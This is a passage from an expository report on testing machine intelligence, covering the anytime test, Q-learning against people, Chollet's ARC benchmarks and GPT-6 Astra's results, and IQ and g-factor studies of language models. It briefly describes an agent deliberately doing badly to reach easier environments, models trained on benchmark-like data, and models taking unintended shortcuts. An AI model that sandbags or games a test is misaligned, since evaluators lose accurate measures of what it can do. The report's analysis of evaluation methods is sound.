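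Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe then designed an "anytime" test, meant to work for any creature or machine, at any speed, and to give a usable score whenever the tester stops it. They replaced Legg and Hutter's complexity measure with one that a computer can calculate, which takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. They also restricted the environments. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average zero. The agent must always be able to affect its future rewards, which rules out traps like the one Leike and Hutter later used.

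The procedure is short:

1. Start with a very simple environment and a time limit of one microsecond.
2. When the time is up, record the agent's average reward.
3. Adjust the difficulty in proportion to the reward. A reward of 1 raises it by half, and a reward of −1 cuts it by half.
4. Increase the time limit by half and move to an environment the agent has not seen.
5. When the tester stops the test, average the rewards from all the environments.

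The third step discourages an agent from cheating by doing badly on purpose to get back to easy environments, because the negative rewards it would receive on the way count towards its score.

The procedure penalizes slow agents. The time limit exceeds one second only after about 35 environments. A person who needs a second to make a move would score zero in all of them, and those zeros stay in the average. Even with perfect play in every later environment, the person's score would be only about 0.25 after six minutes and about 0.4 after a full day.

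Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intend speed to matter in short tests, but also offer a version that counts moves instead of time. A tester can also start with a longer time limit if the agent is known to be slow. This is sensible, but it requires some prior knowledge of the agent, and different starting limits would make scores harder to compare.

### People against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave people and a machine a simplified version of the test that had a fixed set of difficulty levels and did not take speed into account. The people were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. The machine ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and updates it as it goes.

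Each test had seven environments, each a small network of three to nine cells. The player moved from cell to cell along connections that had been chosen at random. Two computer-controlled characters, called Good and Evil, also moved through the network, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see every cell but did not know which character was which. The player had 20 moves in the smallest network and 80 in the largest, with a total of 350 across all seven environments.

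The researchers tried to keep familiar meanings out of the display. They showed the cells as coloured squares and the characters as abstract symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given people a hint. They made the rewards easy to read, with an upward arrow in a green circle for a gain and a downward arrow in a red circle for a loss. People also received written instructions. The test therefore still relied on some prior knowledge, but very little of what the participants knew could help them find Good.

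They generated 20 such tests and gave each one to one person and to Q-learning. People earned an average reward of 0.237 per move, and the algorithm earned 0.259. Random play would earn about zero. The difference between people and Q-learning was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.51), although the method used in the invented twenty-puzzle announcement would make Q-learning "1.1 times smarter than humans". The size of the network made no significant difference either.

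A non-significant result does not prove that people and the algorithm were equally good. Working back from the published statistics gives a plausible range for the true difference, from a human lead of about 0.05 to an algorithm lead of about 0.09. The experiment is too small to show which was slightly better, but it makes a large human advantage on this test unlikely.

More complex patterns lowered rewards for both people and Q-learning, especially for Q-learning. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.44 for the algorithm and −0.26 for people. When each network size was analysed separately, the effect was significant at all seven sizes for the algorithm but at only two for people. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest that this may be because people cannot forget one environment before starting the next, whereas the algorithm can start afresh, but they would need more data to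 confirm it.

The comparison also favoured the algorithm because the researchers tuned it beforehand. Q-learning has two settings, which control how quickly it changes its estimates and how much it values later rewards. The researchers tried 400 combinations, running each for 1,000 sessions of 10,000 moves in randomly generated environments, and kept one that worked well. This tuning took four billion moves, while each person made 350 in the whole test. The algorithm therefore started the test with settings that suited environments of that kind, which counts as prior knowledge under this report's definition, even though it had not memorised any of the test environments.

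### Why people did no better

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues do not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they cautiously concluded that the test was not general enough, rather than that people are no more intelligent than the algorithm.

One objection to this reasoning is that if researchers reject a test whenever people don't score highest, the test can never show that a machine has caught up. But the researchers had to check the test against something, and few people would dispute their intuition in this case. The participants could hold a conversation or teach a class, which a table of expected rewards for a few cells cannot do. The same check is much less useful for a new system whose abilities are still unknown.

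One explanation for the result is that people's usual advantage comes from prior knowledge, which they could not use here. The cells were joined at random and had no left or right, so experience of moving around was little help. The masked video games discussed earlier support this explanation, but people still needed far fewer actions than the learning program when the pictures were scrambled, so the loss of familiar pictures probably doesn't fully explain the result.

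The choice of environments may matter as much. Legg and Veness suspect that simple, random patterns suit algorithms better than people. They also point out that the environments did not come from random programs on a universal machine, so the result is weaker evidence about universal intelligence than it might seem. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the heavy weighting of simple environments, and they note that even complicated environments of this kind leave no room for rich interaction. Good and Evil repeat their moves whatever the player does, and players learn little in one network that helps in the next, so people who are good at building on earlier lessons or predicting what others will do have no chance to show it.

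Researchers could test these explanations separately. They could keep the same networks but present them as rooms with doors, and represent Good and Evil as a friendly character and a monster. If people then did much better, their inability to use prior knowledge would explain much of their original result. Researchers could also keep the abstract symbols but make each environment build on the one before. If people then outperformed Q-learning, the original test probably didn't measure the ability to accumulate knowledge. Longer sessions alone might not improve people's results relative to Q-learning's, because Q-learning needs many moves to learn well and could gain more from the extra time.

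How to interpret the result also depends on what counts as intelligence. If it is whatever remains once knowledge is taken away, the result may simply show that people are not very good at finding arbitrary patterns in a few dozen moves. But the test removed much of what it was supposed to measure if intelligence includes gathering and reusing knowledge. This second view fits people better, since they build on what they have already learned, but it makes a test without prior knowledge a strange way to measure them.

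### Later proposals

One response was to add other agents to the test. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, suggest that the earlier test failed to place people and machines on one scale partly because it hardly measured social intelligence. They study environments where several agents compete by splitting the rewards in a cell, or cooperate by pooling them.

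This is circular, because the difficulty of a social test depends on how intelligent the other agents are, and measuring their intelligence requires a test. The proposed solution, the Darwin-Wallace distribution, imitates evolution. The first generation consists mostly of very simple programs. Programs that earn little reward are more likely to be replaced, so each generation should be more intelligent than the last, without anyone having to rate the agents in advance. The researchers admit that the scheme has many practical problems. It also still starts from a reference machine, which determines the first generation and the environments.

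*Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, questions whether a short test could work for every kind of mind. It treats intelligence as success spread evenly over everything a learner can perceive. An assessor can measure this thoroughly by resampling the learner's whole range of situations and responses, but that takes a great deal of work. The preprint argues that any shortcut requires the assessor and the learner to be closely similar, and that without this similarity the assessor cannot rank learners both accurately and efficiently.

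The argument depends on that definition of intelligence, and it does not rule out a slow and thorough test. But it is consistent with how people usually test one another. An examiner who asks a student twenty questions can guess how the student would handle thousands of others, because the examiner can assume that the student sees, remembers and gets confused in roughly familiar ways. The examiner has much less reason to make that guess about a new kind of machine, and would need to ask it far more questions.

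## Can prior knowledge be held equal instead of removed?

People did badly on tests that removed their prior knowledge. Chollet proposed keeping only a small stock of knowledge that every person has and that a designer could give to a machine. If all test-takers start with the same knowledge, the tester can compare how much each still has to learn. He designed the ARC puzzles to do this. A small network trained on little except ARC puzzles now scores higher on one set of them than the average person who tried it. That result is evidence about the puzzles as well as the network.

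### Dividing skill by what it cost

Since developers can buy as much skill as they like with unlimited built-in knowledge or training data, Chollet divides skill by what went into it. Each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

He averages this over a chosen range of tasks and over the courses of practice the system might go through, giving more weight to the more likely courses.

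- Skill is the level of performance at which the system counts as having solved the task. The tester decides how much each task is worth, which is its value.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of a good solution that neither the practice nor the system's starting state supplies. It is 0 if the simplest program that handles the practice perfectly would also pass the test.
- Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains before it starts to practise.
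- Experience is the relevant information that practice supplies and the system has not yet absorbed, measured against the length of the solution.

Chollet measures all the shares by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter did for the complexity of environments. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long, but only 300 bits are needed to specify it given the system's starting state. The system's priors are then 0.7, because the starting state supplies 700 of the 1,000 bits.

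Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty, the least familiar term, with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits both examples is "true if greater than zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

This table compares two systems that reach equal skill, one from 10 examples and the other from 10,000. The numbers are invented, and value and skill are 1 in every row. The third row adds a system whose designers built in most of the solution.

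| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from 10 examples | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Learns from 10,000 examples | 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Learns from 10 examples, with most of the solution built in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow learner needs a thousand times as many examples as the quick one but scores an eighth as much, because Chollet measures experience by the amount of useful information received, not the number of examples. The slow learner's experience can exceed 1 because it has to receive the same information several times. If a quick learner has understood everything after ten steps, Chollet does not count the next ninety as experience, but he counts all hundred for a slow learner that needs them.

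The system in the third row learned from only 10 examples but still comes last. Its built-in knowledge counts against it twice, because it raises the priors and leaves less of the solution for the system to discover.

A system with almost no priors therefore gets no credit for ignorance alone, because its score depends on how much practice it needed to make up for the missing knowledge. If the system in the invented twenty-puzzle example scored 18 after a dozen practice puzzles, the measure would rate it very highly. If it needed ten million, it could rate below an ordinary person. Knowledge unrelated to the task, such as knowing that Paris exists, barely affects the score, so the laboratory gains very little by showing that its system lacks it.

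### The terms nobody can measure

Testers can measure skill, but they cannot measure generalisation difficulty, priors or experience for a real model, because all three depend on shortest programs, which no general method can find. There is no agreed way even to estimate how much of a puzzle's solution a large language model contains. Testers also have to choose the range of tasks and the value of each, so two testers could disagree about the result even if they had all the other numbers.

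Chollet calls the formula a guide for research and concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, on tasks that both can learn, and setting a level of skill that both can reach. The system that reaches that level with less experience is the more intelligent one.

The twenty-puzzle comparison does none of this. It compares the highest scores that the system and the staff reached, and nobody recorded how much the system practiced. A better version would set a target score of, say, 6 puzzles and count how many practice puzzles the system needed to reach it, compared with none for the staff, as far as anyone knows.

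### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published the first 1,000 ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Each puzzle illustrates its hidden rule with about three pairs of grids. The solver is then given a new grid and has to work out the size of the answer grid and draw all of it. Chollet allowed three attempts.

He listed the knowledge that the puzzles assume, following Spelke's account of what infants start with:

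- Objects hold together, persist when something covers them, and affect each other by contact.
- Some changes make sense as the pursuit of a goal.
- Small quantities, up to about ten, can be counted, compared, added and subtracted.
- Shapes can be rotated, reflected, enlarged, connected or placed inside one another.

Developers can't build the answers into their systems because the puzzles are hidden, and three examples are too few to train on in the usual way. Chollet made most of the puzzles by hand because a developer could have reverse-engineered a program that generated them.

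He first checked human performance with only three people, all with high IQs, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. Researchers later gave the 800 public puzzles to workers recruited online, who averaged 76% on the training set and 64% on the evaluation set. For 790 of the 800 puzzles, at least one worker found the solution. The claim that humans can solve ARC is therefore true of people collectively, but a typical person misses about a third of the evaluation puzzles.

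Machines took several years to approach these scores. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best score rose to just over 50% in the 2024 competition.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that combine several steps. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by ARC Prize, reports that more than 400 untrained people tested the puzzles and that a typical puzzle took them about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize gives 60% as the average human score. According to a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, it is unclear which puzzles this average covers, which matters because the public training puzzles are easier. The post still concludes that AI has overtaken people in both ability and cost. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at a cost of $1.90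 per puzzle, while the human testers received $5 per puzzle plus a fee for turning up.

By then ARC Prize had found a sign that developers could use training data to give a model skill at these puzzles too. ARC files store colours as numbers. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on a puzzle, its reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, which is the correct ARC code, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material.

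Hiding the test puzzles does not prevent this. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. If the invented puzzles cover the range of possible puzzles densely enough, every hidden puzzle will closely resemble one of them. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that this has happened with both earlier versions of the test, "either incidentally or intentionally".

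### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, launched in March 2026, replaces puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what they have learned.

The designers tried to keep other knowledge out of the games. The games contain no letters, numerals or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and green does not mean "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers asked whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They also specified that random play should not solve a level more than once in 10,000 tries, although some tutorial levels are easier.

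Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and deliberately unlike the public ones, so that practice on the public games should help less.

ARC Prize scores each level a system completes by dividing the number of actions in the human baseline by the number the system took, then squaring the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 earns 25% for the level. ARC Prize stops a system after five times the human baseline. Later levels count for more, and a system gets full marks for a game only if it finishes every level.

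This is the closest the series comes to measuring experience. Every action gives the player new information about the game, so a player who needs fewer actions has presumably learned more from each. But *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that the score ignores both the time a system spends reasoning and any computation outside the game. A system could simulate a thousand moves before making one, whereas the human testers had a limit of 20 to 30 minutes.

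### The people behind the ARC-AGI-3 baseline

ARC Prize paid members of the public at least $115 to attend 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

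That rule is the basis for the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. In the published records for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players of one game finished it, but only 2 of 12 finished another. The hidden games are harder, so their completion rate may well be lower.

The baseline also leaves out people who got stuck, because the "median human" for each level is the median number of actions among only the players who completed it. Everyone may complete an easy first level, but in the game that only two people finished, the baseline for the last level comes from those two. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, and changed to the median in 2026 because one lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could meet.

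OpenAI used the same records to estimate that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the official formula. The launch comparison, in which humans "solve 100%" and the best model scored 0.5%, is therefore somewhat misleading, because the human figure measures whether anyone could finish each game, while the model's figure measures how efficiently one system played them all. The gap between humans and the best model in March was still enormous.

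### The two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Six months later, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on the hidden games it uses for commercial models. The two harnesses handle the model's memory differently. With the Standard harness, the model writes notes to itself and decides which ones to keep. The Provider Adapter adds retained reasoning and condensed histories, the two features that had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

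ARC Prize ran both with several settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores about the same however much it reasons, as long as its memory is intact. When it has only its notes, the amount of reasoning makes a large difference, though oddly it does better with no extra reasoning than with a little. TNW points out that Astra with no extra reasoning in the adapter beats Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. Most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore seems to come from remembering the game rather than working it out.

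ARC Prize had good reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. In earlier tests, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The researchers had designed the harness while looking at a few of the games, so the first result partly reflected their own intelligence.

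The Provider Adapter is a different sort of help because it manages memory in a general way and contains no advice about how to play. ARC Prize's description of it does not fit very well with the claim, made by critics in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that Astra's record scores come from heavy prompt optimisation. The better complaint in the article is that rival developers cannot use this proprietary layer. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing companies' models, but there is a decent case for using 99.9% to compare Astra with people, who kept their own memories throughout.

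On that second comparison, Astra at its maximum setting used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Instead, once the best models understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as a person.

The comparison is different for other resources. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Human pay mostly compensates testers for their time, so it is a poor measure of the resources used in thinking. ARC Prize calculated that the electricity equivalent of a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

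### Systems that learned little besides the puzzles

Astra has vast prior training, so it is nearly the opposite of an untaught system. The systems closest to what the laboratory claims to have are small networks that never trained on ordinary text or photographs. The table gives their size as the number of internal values that training can adjust.

| System | Size | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
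|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | The single puzzle in front of it | 20–34%, depending on the set | About 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | ARC-type puzzles and altered copies | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | ARC-type puzzles and altered copies | About 40% claimed, 32% verified | 2% verified |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | ARC puzzles and altered copies | About 76% | About 17% |

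Some of these scores are more trustworthy than others. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* explains that the foundation runs and verifies tests on semi-private puzzles for the first two versions of ARC-AGI, while developers report their own results on public puzzles. The scores for the Tiny Recursive Model and Cognizant's model are self-reported results on public puzzles. Sapient Intelligence's Hierarchical Reasoning Model scored about eight points lower when ARC Prize tested it on puzzles its developers had not seen.

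Sapient described a design inspired by the brain, with one part that works quickly and another that works slowly. ARC Prize analyzed the system in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) and found that this design contributed little. An ordinary network of the same size scored within about five percentage points of it. A loop in which the system repeatedly revises its own answer contributed much more, especially during training.

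ARC Prize also tested where the system's learning came from. The system trains on the worked examples that accompany the test puzzles, but not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed all the other training puzzles, the score on the public set fell only from about 41% to 31%. Most of the system's success therefore came from studying the puzzles it was about to face rather than from lessons carried over from others, which makes it more like CompressARC than its larger training set suggests.

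Chollet's theory separates the process that learns from the program it produces, and attributes intelligence only to the process. A trained network that can no longer change is such a program, with a certain amount of skill. Assessing the intelligence of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model therefore means assessing its whole training procedure, including people's choices about how to alter the puzzles. If the laboratory in the twenty-puzzle example tested a finished network, the score of 18 describes that network's skill, and the claim about intelligence has to be about the procedure that trained it.

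Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the newest and strongest of these small systems, a model that a single graphics processor can train and test in a little over four hours. The model's designers kept the two-dimensional layout of the grids, showed the model a worked example alongside each question and trained it to predict several cells at once. Combining eight of these models brings the scores to about 80% on ARC-AGI-1 and 22% on ARC-AGI-2.

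The single model scored 76% on the public evaluation set, where online workers averaged 64%. It can only complete coloured grids, and Cognizant says that specialised models are not a replacement for large general ones.

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a machine with human-level performance on ARC could learn a wide range of everyday tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and warned that the puzzles might be solvable by shortcuts. The evidence from ARC-AGI-1 has since supported his warning more than his suggestion.

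Fewer results are available for untaught systems on ARC-AGI-3. A small image network called StochasticGoose won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games. It learned during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and used these predictions to explore as many possibilities as it could until it happened to win. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) contrasts this with more than 1,200 people who played over 3,900 preview games, most of them successfully. StochasticGoose scored much higher than the best large model did at launch (0.5%), but on different and far fewer games.

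### How equal is the prior knowledge?

Chollet acknowledges that his list of core knowledge is a human choice. He set out to measure a human-like form of intelligence, on tasks that matter to people. This makes ARC a reasonable way to compare a person with a machine that already has a sense of objects and number. It is a worse way to assess a machine that starts with nothing, because the machine would get the same score whether it failed because it learns badly or because nobody gave it the idea of an object. To hold prior knowledge equal, somebody has to supply it to the machine first. Liao and Gu did this by building useful assumptions into CompressARC, and others rely on training puzzles.

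People bring more than core knowledge to these games. An adult playing an unexplained game probably knows that games have levels, that keys usually move something and that reaching a new place is often progress. People also see each frame as a picture, while the models in OpenAI's tests received it as text. A person given each frame as 4,096 numbers would probably find the games much harder.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize cites the Duke result as evidence that neither perception nor the format holds the models back, because the same model played one game almost perfectly once it had a good strategy. But that strategy came with code for extracting information from earlier frames, so the result does not cleanly separate perception from planning.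 Having people play the games from the grids of numbers could settle more of the disagreement.

Developers may also train their systems on the test's format. The hidden puzzles in the first two versions were new examples of a familiar kind, and the team that won the 2025 competition with 24% on ARC-AGI-2 used artificially generated puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 offers fewer public examples, and ARC Prize limits its official results to systems that nobody has specially prepared for the games. But it cannot inspect everything in a commercial model's training, and the format is well known, since people and programs have submitted nearly a million results on the public games. Outsiders cannot tell from Astra's scores how much it practised on similar games, if at all.

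The hardest problem is that ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions taken inside the game, while Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience together. Astra used half as many actions as people, which is good evidence that it learns these games from less experience of them, but not that it would do so if it started with the same prior knowledge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* warns that a machine with extensive task-specific knowledge that people lack would mostly demonstrate its developers' cleverness.

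One reply is that people also bring decades of experience to the games, which were designed so that anything beyond core knowledge would be useless. If the design works, Astra's training on much of the internet helps it no more than a law degree helps a human player. But ARC Prize argued in its own March paper that the reasoning ability of such models, unlike that of people, is tied to their knowledge of a field. Either Astra has since overcome this limit, which would be a major advance in general intelligence, or its training covered something close enough to the games, which would be another case of skill gained through training. Both explanations predict a score near 100%, so such a score can't distinguish between them.

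The laboratory in the twenty-puzzle example is in a better position than OpenAI here. If its system did start from scratch, the complete training record may be small enough for someone else to read.

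## Does a human intelligence test measure general intelligence in a machine?

Nobody has yet shown that a human intelligence test measures general intelligence in a machine. A short puzzle test is evidence of a person's general ability because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers would have to establish that correlation separately for machines. They have found similar correlations among language models, but partly because some models are bigger or newer than others, and those results provide very little evidence about a system that has learned only puzzles.

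### Why a puzzle score says something about a person

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even quite different ones. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at rotating shapes in their heads and at remembering lists of digits. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With a correlation of 0.5, we would expect someone who scores 15 points above average on one test to score 7 or 8 points above average on another that uses the same scale.

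The g factor summarises this pattern in a single number per person. If every test correlated 0.7 with the factor, any two tests would correlate 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other, and the factor would account for 49% of the variation in scores. In real samples of people it accounts for 40 to 50%. The g factor also predicts educational attainment, job performance and health, so a person's score on twenty puzzles is weak evidence of how they will do at very different tasks. The evidence is weak because at least half of the variation has other causes.

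Psychologists disagree about why scores on different tests correlate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the well-established statistical pattern from the theory that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that the scores correlate because each test draws on a sample of many small abilities and the samples overlap. An employer choosing between applicants can ignore this dispute, but it matters more for machines because, if Thomson was right, a machine built from a different set of abilities need not show the same correlations.

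### What would have to be the same in a machine

A human test measures the same thing in machines only if it has measurement invariance, the condition that a score reflects the same ability in every group tested. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, describes how researchers check this. They model each score as:

score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The intercept is the score of someone with an ability of zero, and the loading is the number of points that each unit of ability adds. Researchers estimate these values for a sample of people and a sample of machines, then check whether each value matches across the two samples.

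In the invented twenty-puzzle example, suppose a person scores 2 points plus 4 for each unit of general intelligence. The system also gains 4 points per unit, but the assumptions in its design alone give it 14 points. The staff's average of 6 and the system's 18 then both correspond to one unit. The loadings (4 points per unit) match, which meets a weaker condition called metric invariance. The intercepts (2 and 14) differ, and that accounts for the whole difference in scores.

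The laboratory can't rule this out, because it has one system and one test. It could treat saved checkpoints as separate test-takers, but they would differ mainly in how long they had trained.

Some of the clearest failures of measurement invariance involve personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a standard questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers did not group into the five traits that psychologists find in people. Even so, the questionnaire sometimes did well on the usual check of internal consistency. An IQ test might hold up better because its questions have right answers, but internal consistency is evidently not enough to show that a test measures the same thing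 in a machine as in a person.

### A 960-line program with an average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that scored close to the human average. The program identified the type of question from keywords such as "next" and "sequence" and then applied a stored method. For a number series, it checked whether the numbers fitted a common pattern, such as adding or multiplying by the same amount each time. For word-completion questions, it searched a word list.

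The program averaged 96 on twelve tests, against a human average of about 100. Sanghi and Dowe helped it a good deal by rewriting most of the questions by hand before entering them, and by giving it the score expected from guessing on questions it could not accept as input, such as those with pictures. They had not yet written methods for six of the nine question types they list, including matrices and finding the odd one out. That makes some of the scores a little hard to explain, since the published results give only a total for each test.

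The spread of scores is more informative than the average. The program scored between 95 and 112.5 on eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, but 59 and 60 on two others. It did well on tests that emphasised mathematics and patterns and badly on those that emphasised language and general knowledge. A person who scored 112 on one IQ test would very rarely score 59 on another, so the correlation between scores that makes IQ tests useful for people was already missing for this program.

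In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, challenged computer scientists to have a computer take a new set of intelligence tests that the journal would write. He doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that Sanghi and Dowe's small program had already done well on standard tests. Both sides had a point, because the program passed those tests but, as Sanghi and Dowe acknowledged, would have failed a test full of unfamiliar question types.

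### Language models on IQ tests

Language models need much less help to take an IQ test. Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models*, gave a 14-section test to 18 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*, reports that the best models had an estimated IQ of about 125 on the text questions and 103 on the visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79% of the verbal questions correctly but only 53% of the numerical ones. Every model scored zero in a section on counting shapes hidden inside a larger figure.

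No model got more than 20% of the missing-number questions right, although the 2003 program did best on number patterns. The test dates from 1996 and people can score it themselves, so its questions and answers had been in print for decades and may well have been in the models' training data.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on puzzles like Raven's matrices. They used 140 picture puzzles from a public dataset and 200 program-generated text puzzles, which replace the shapes with letters and other symbols. The models either chose from eight answers or wrote their own.

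| Test-taker | Text puzzles, choosing an answer | Text puzzles, writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| People (nine per format) | 43.0% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extended reasoning off | 56.0% | 38.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast, extended reasoning off | 69.0% | 55.5% |

On the same puzzles, Claude scored 13 points higher than the people when it chose an answer and 6 points lower when it had to write one. Nine people are too few for a firm comparison, but the change in Claude's own score between the two formats doesn't depend on them.

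A single verdict is even harder to reach because the results depend on whether the puzzles are presented as text or pictures. People averaged 81.4% on the picture puzzles in an earlier study, nearly twice their score on text, while the models did significantly worse on pictures than on text. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both formats measure fluid intelligence, which should not depend on how a puzzle is presented. But if both formats measured it equally well in people and models, changing the format should not favour one group over the other. The picture and text versions used different puzzles, so part of the gap may come from differences in difficulty.

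Another of their tests can measure different abilities in people and machines. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. People mostly have trouble remembering which boxes they have opened, and their average score rises from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1 when they can see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored near zero on a hard version with pictures. In one case, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. A low score therefore suggests poor memory in a person but difficulty using pictures in a model.

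A machine and a human can also get the same score by different methods. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, cites work in which top reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 matched human accuracy but often used shortcuts that the test designers had not intended.

### What a common factor among models shows

Researchers can look for a g factor in machines by treating each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 language models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, well above the figure for humans, and one factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

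A common factor can arise without anything resembling general intelligence, so finding one is not enough to justify judging a model by a single test. If psychologists tested children aged five to fifteen as one group, vocabulary would correlate strongly with arithmetic and even with shoe size, because all three increase with age. Language models also differ in size and age. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of adjustable values in a model. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size.

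Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores across 19 models and five benchmarks. After he subtracted the general rise in scores over time, it still accounted for 77%, so release dates alone do not explain why scores on different benchmarks tend to improve together. The factor was weaker among the newest models, at 64%, compared with 92% in an earlier group. This might mean that developers have begun to specialise, but the newest group has only four models, so adding one more could easily change the result.

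The choice of tests may have strengthened the factor too. Ilić and Gignac included no spatial tests, and three of their knowledge tests were so alike that they correlated 0.98 or more with each other. They counted HellaSwag as a test of fluid reasoning. In it, the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, such as someone washing a dog. Ilić and Gignac called their result "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence, and left open whether it mostly reflects acquired knowledge.

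The statistical method also matters. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reports eight factors, seven of which improve more with specialised training than with size. It uses varimax rotation, which is designed to find separate factors and tends to break up a general one. Its results therefore don't refute the other studies, but they show that the same kind of data can support a much less unified description.

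None of these studies puts people and models on the same scale. A factor that ranks models could exist even if their scores meant something entirely different from human scores. The studies also cover language models, which learn from broadly similar text. Adding many specialised systems like Cognizant's grid-puzzle model to the sample would weaken the correlations considerably.

### The strange-intelligence argument

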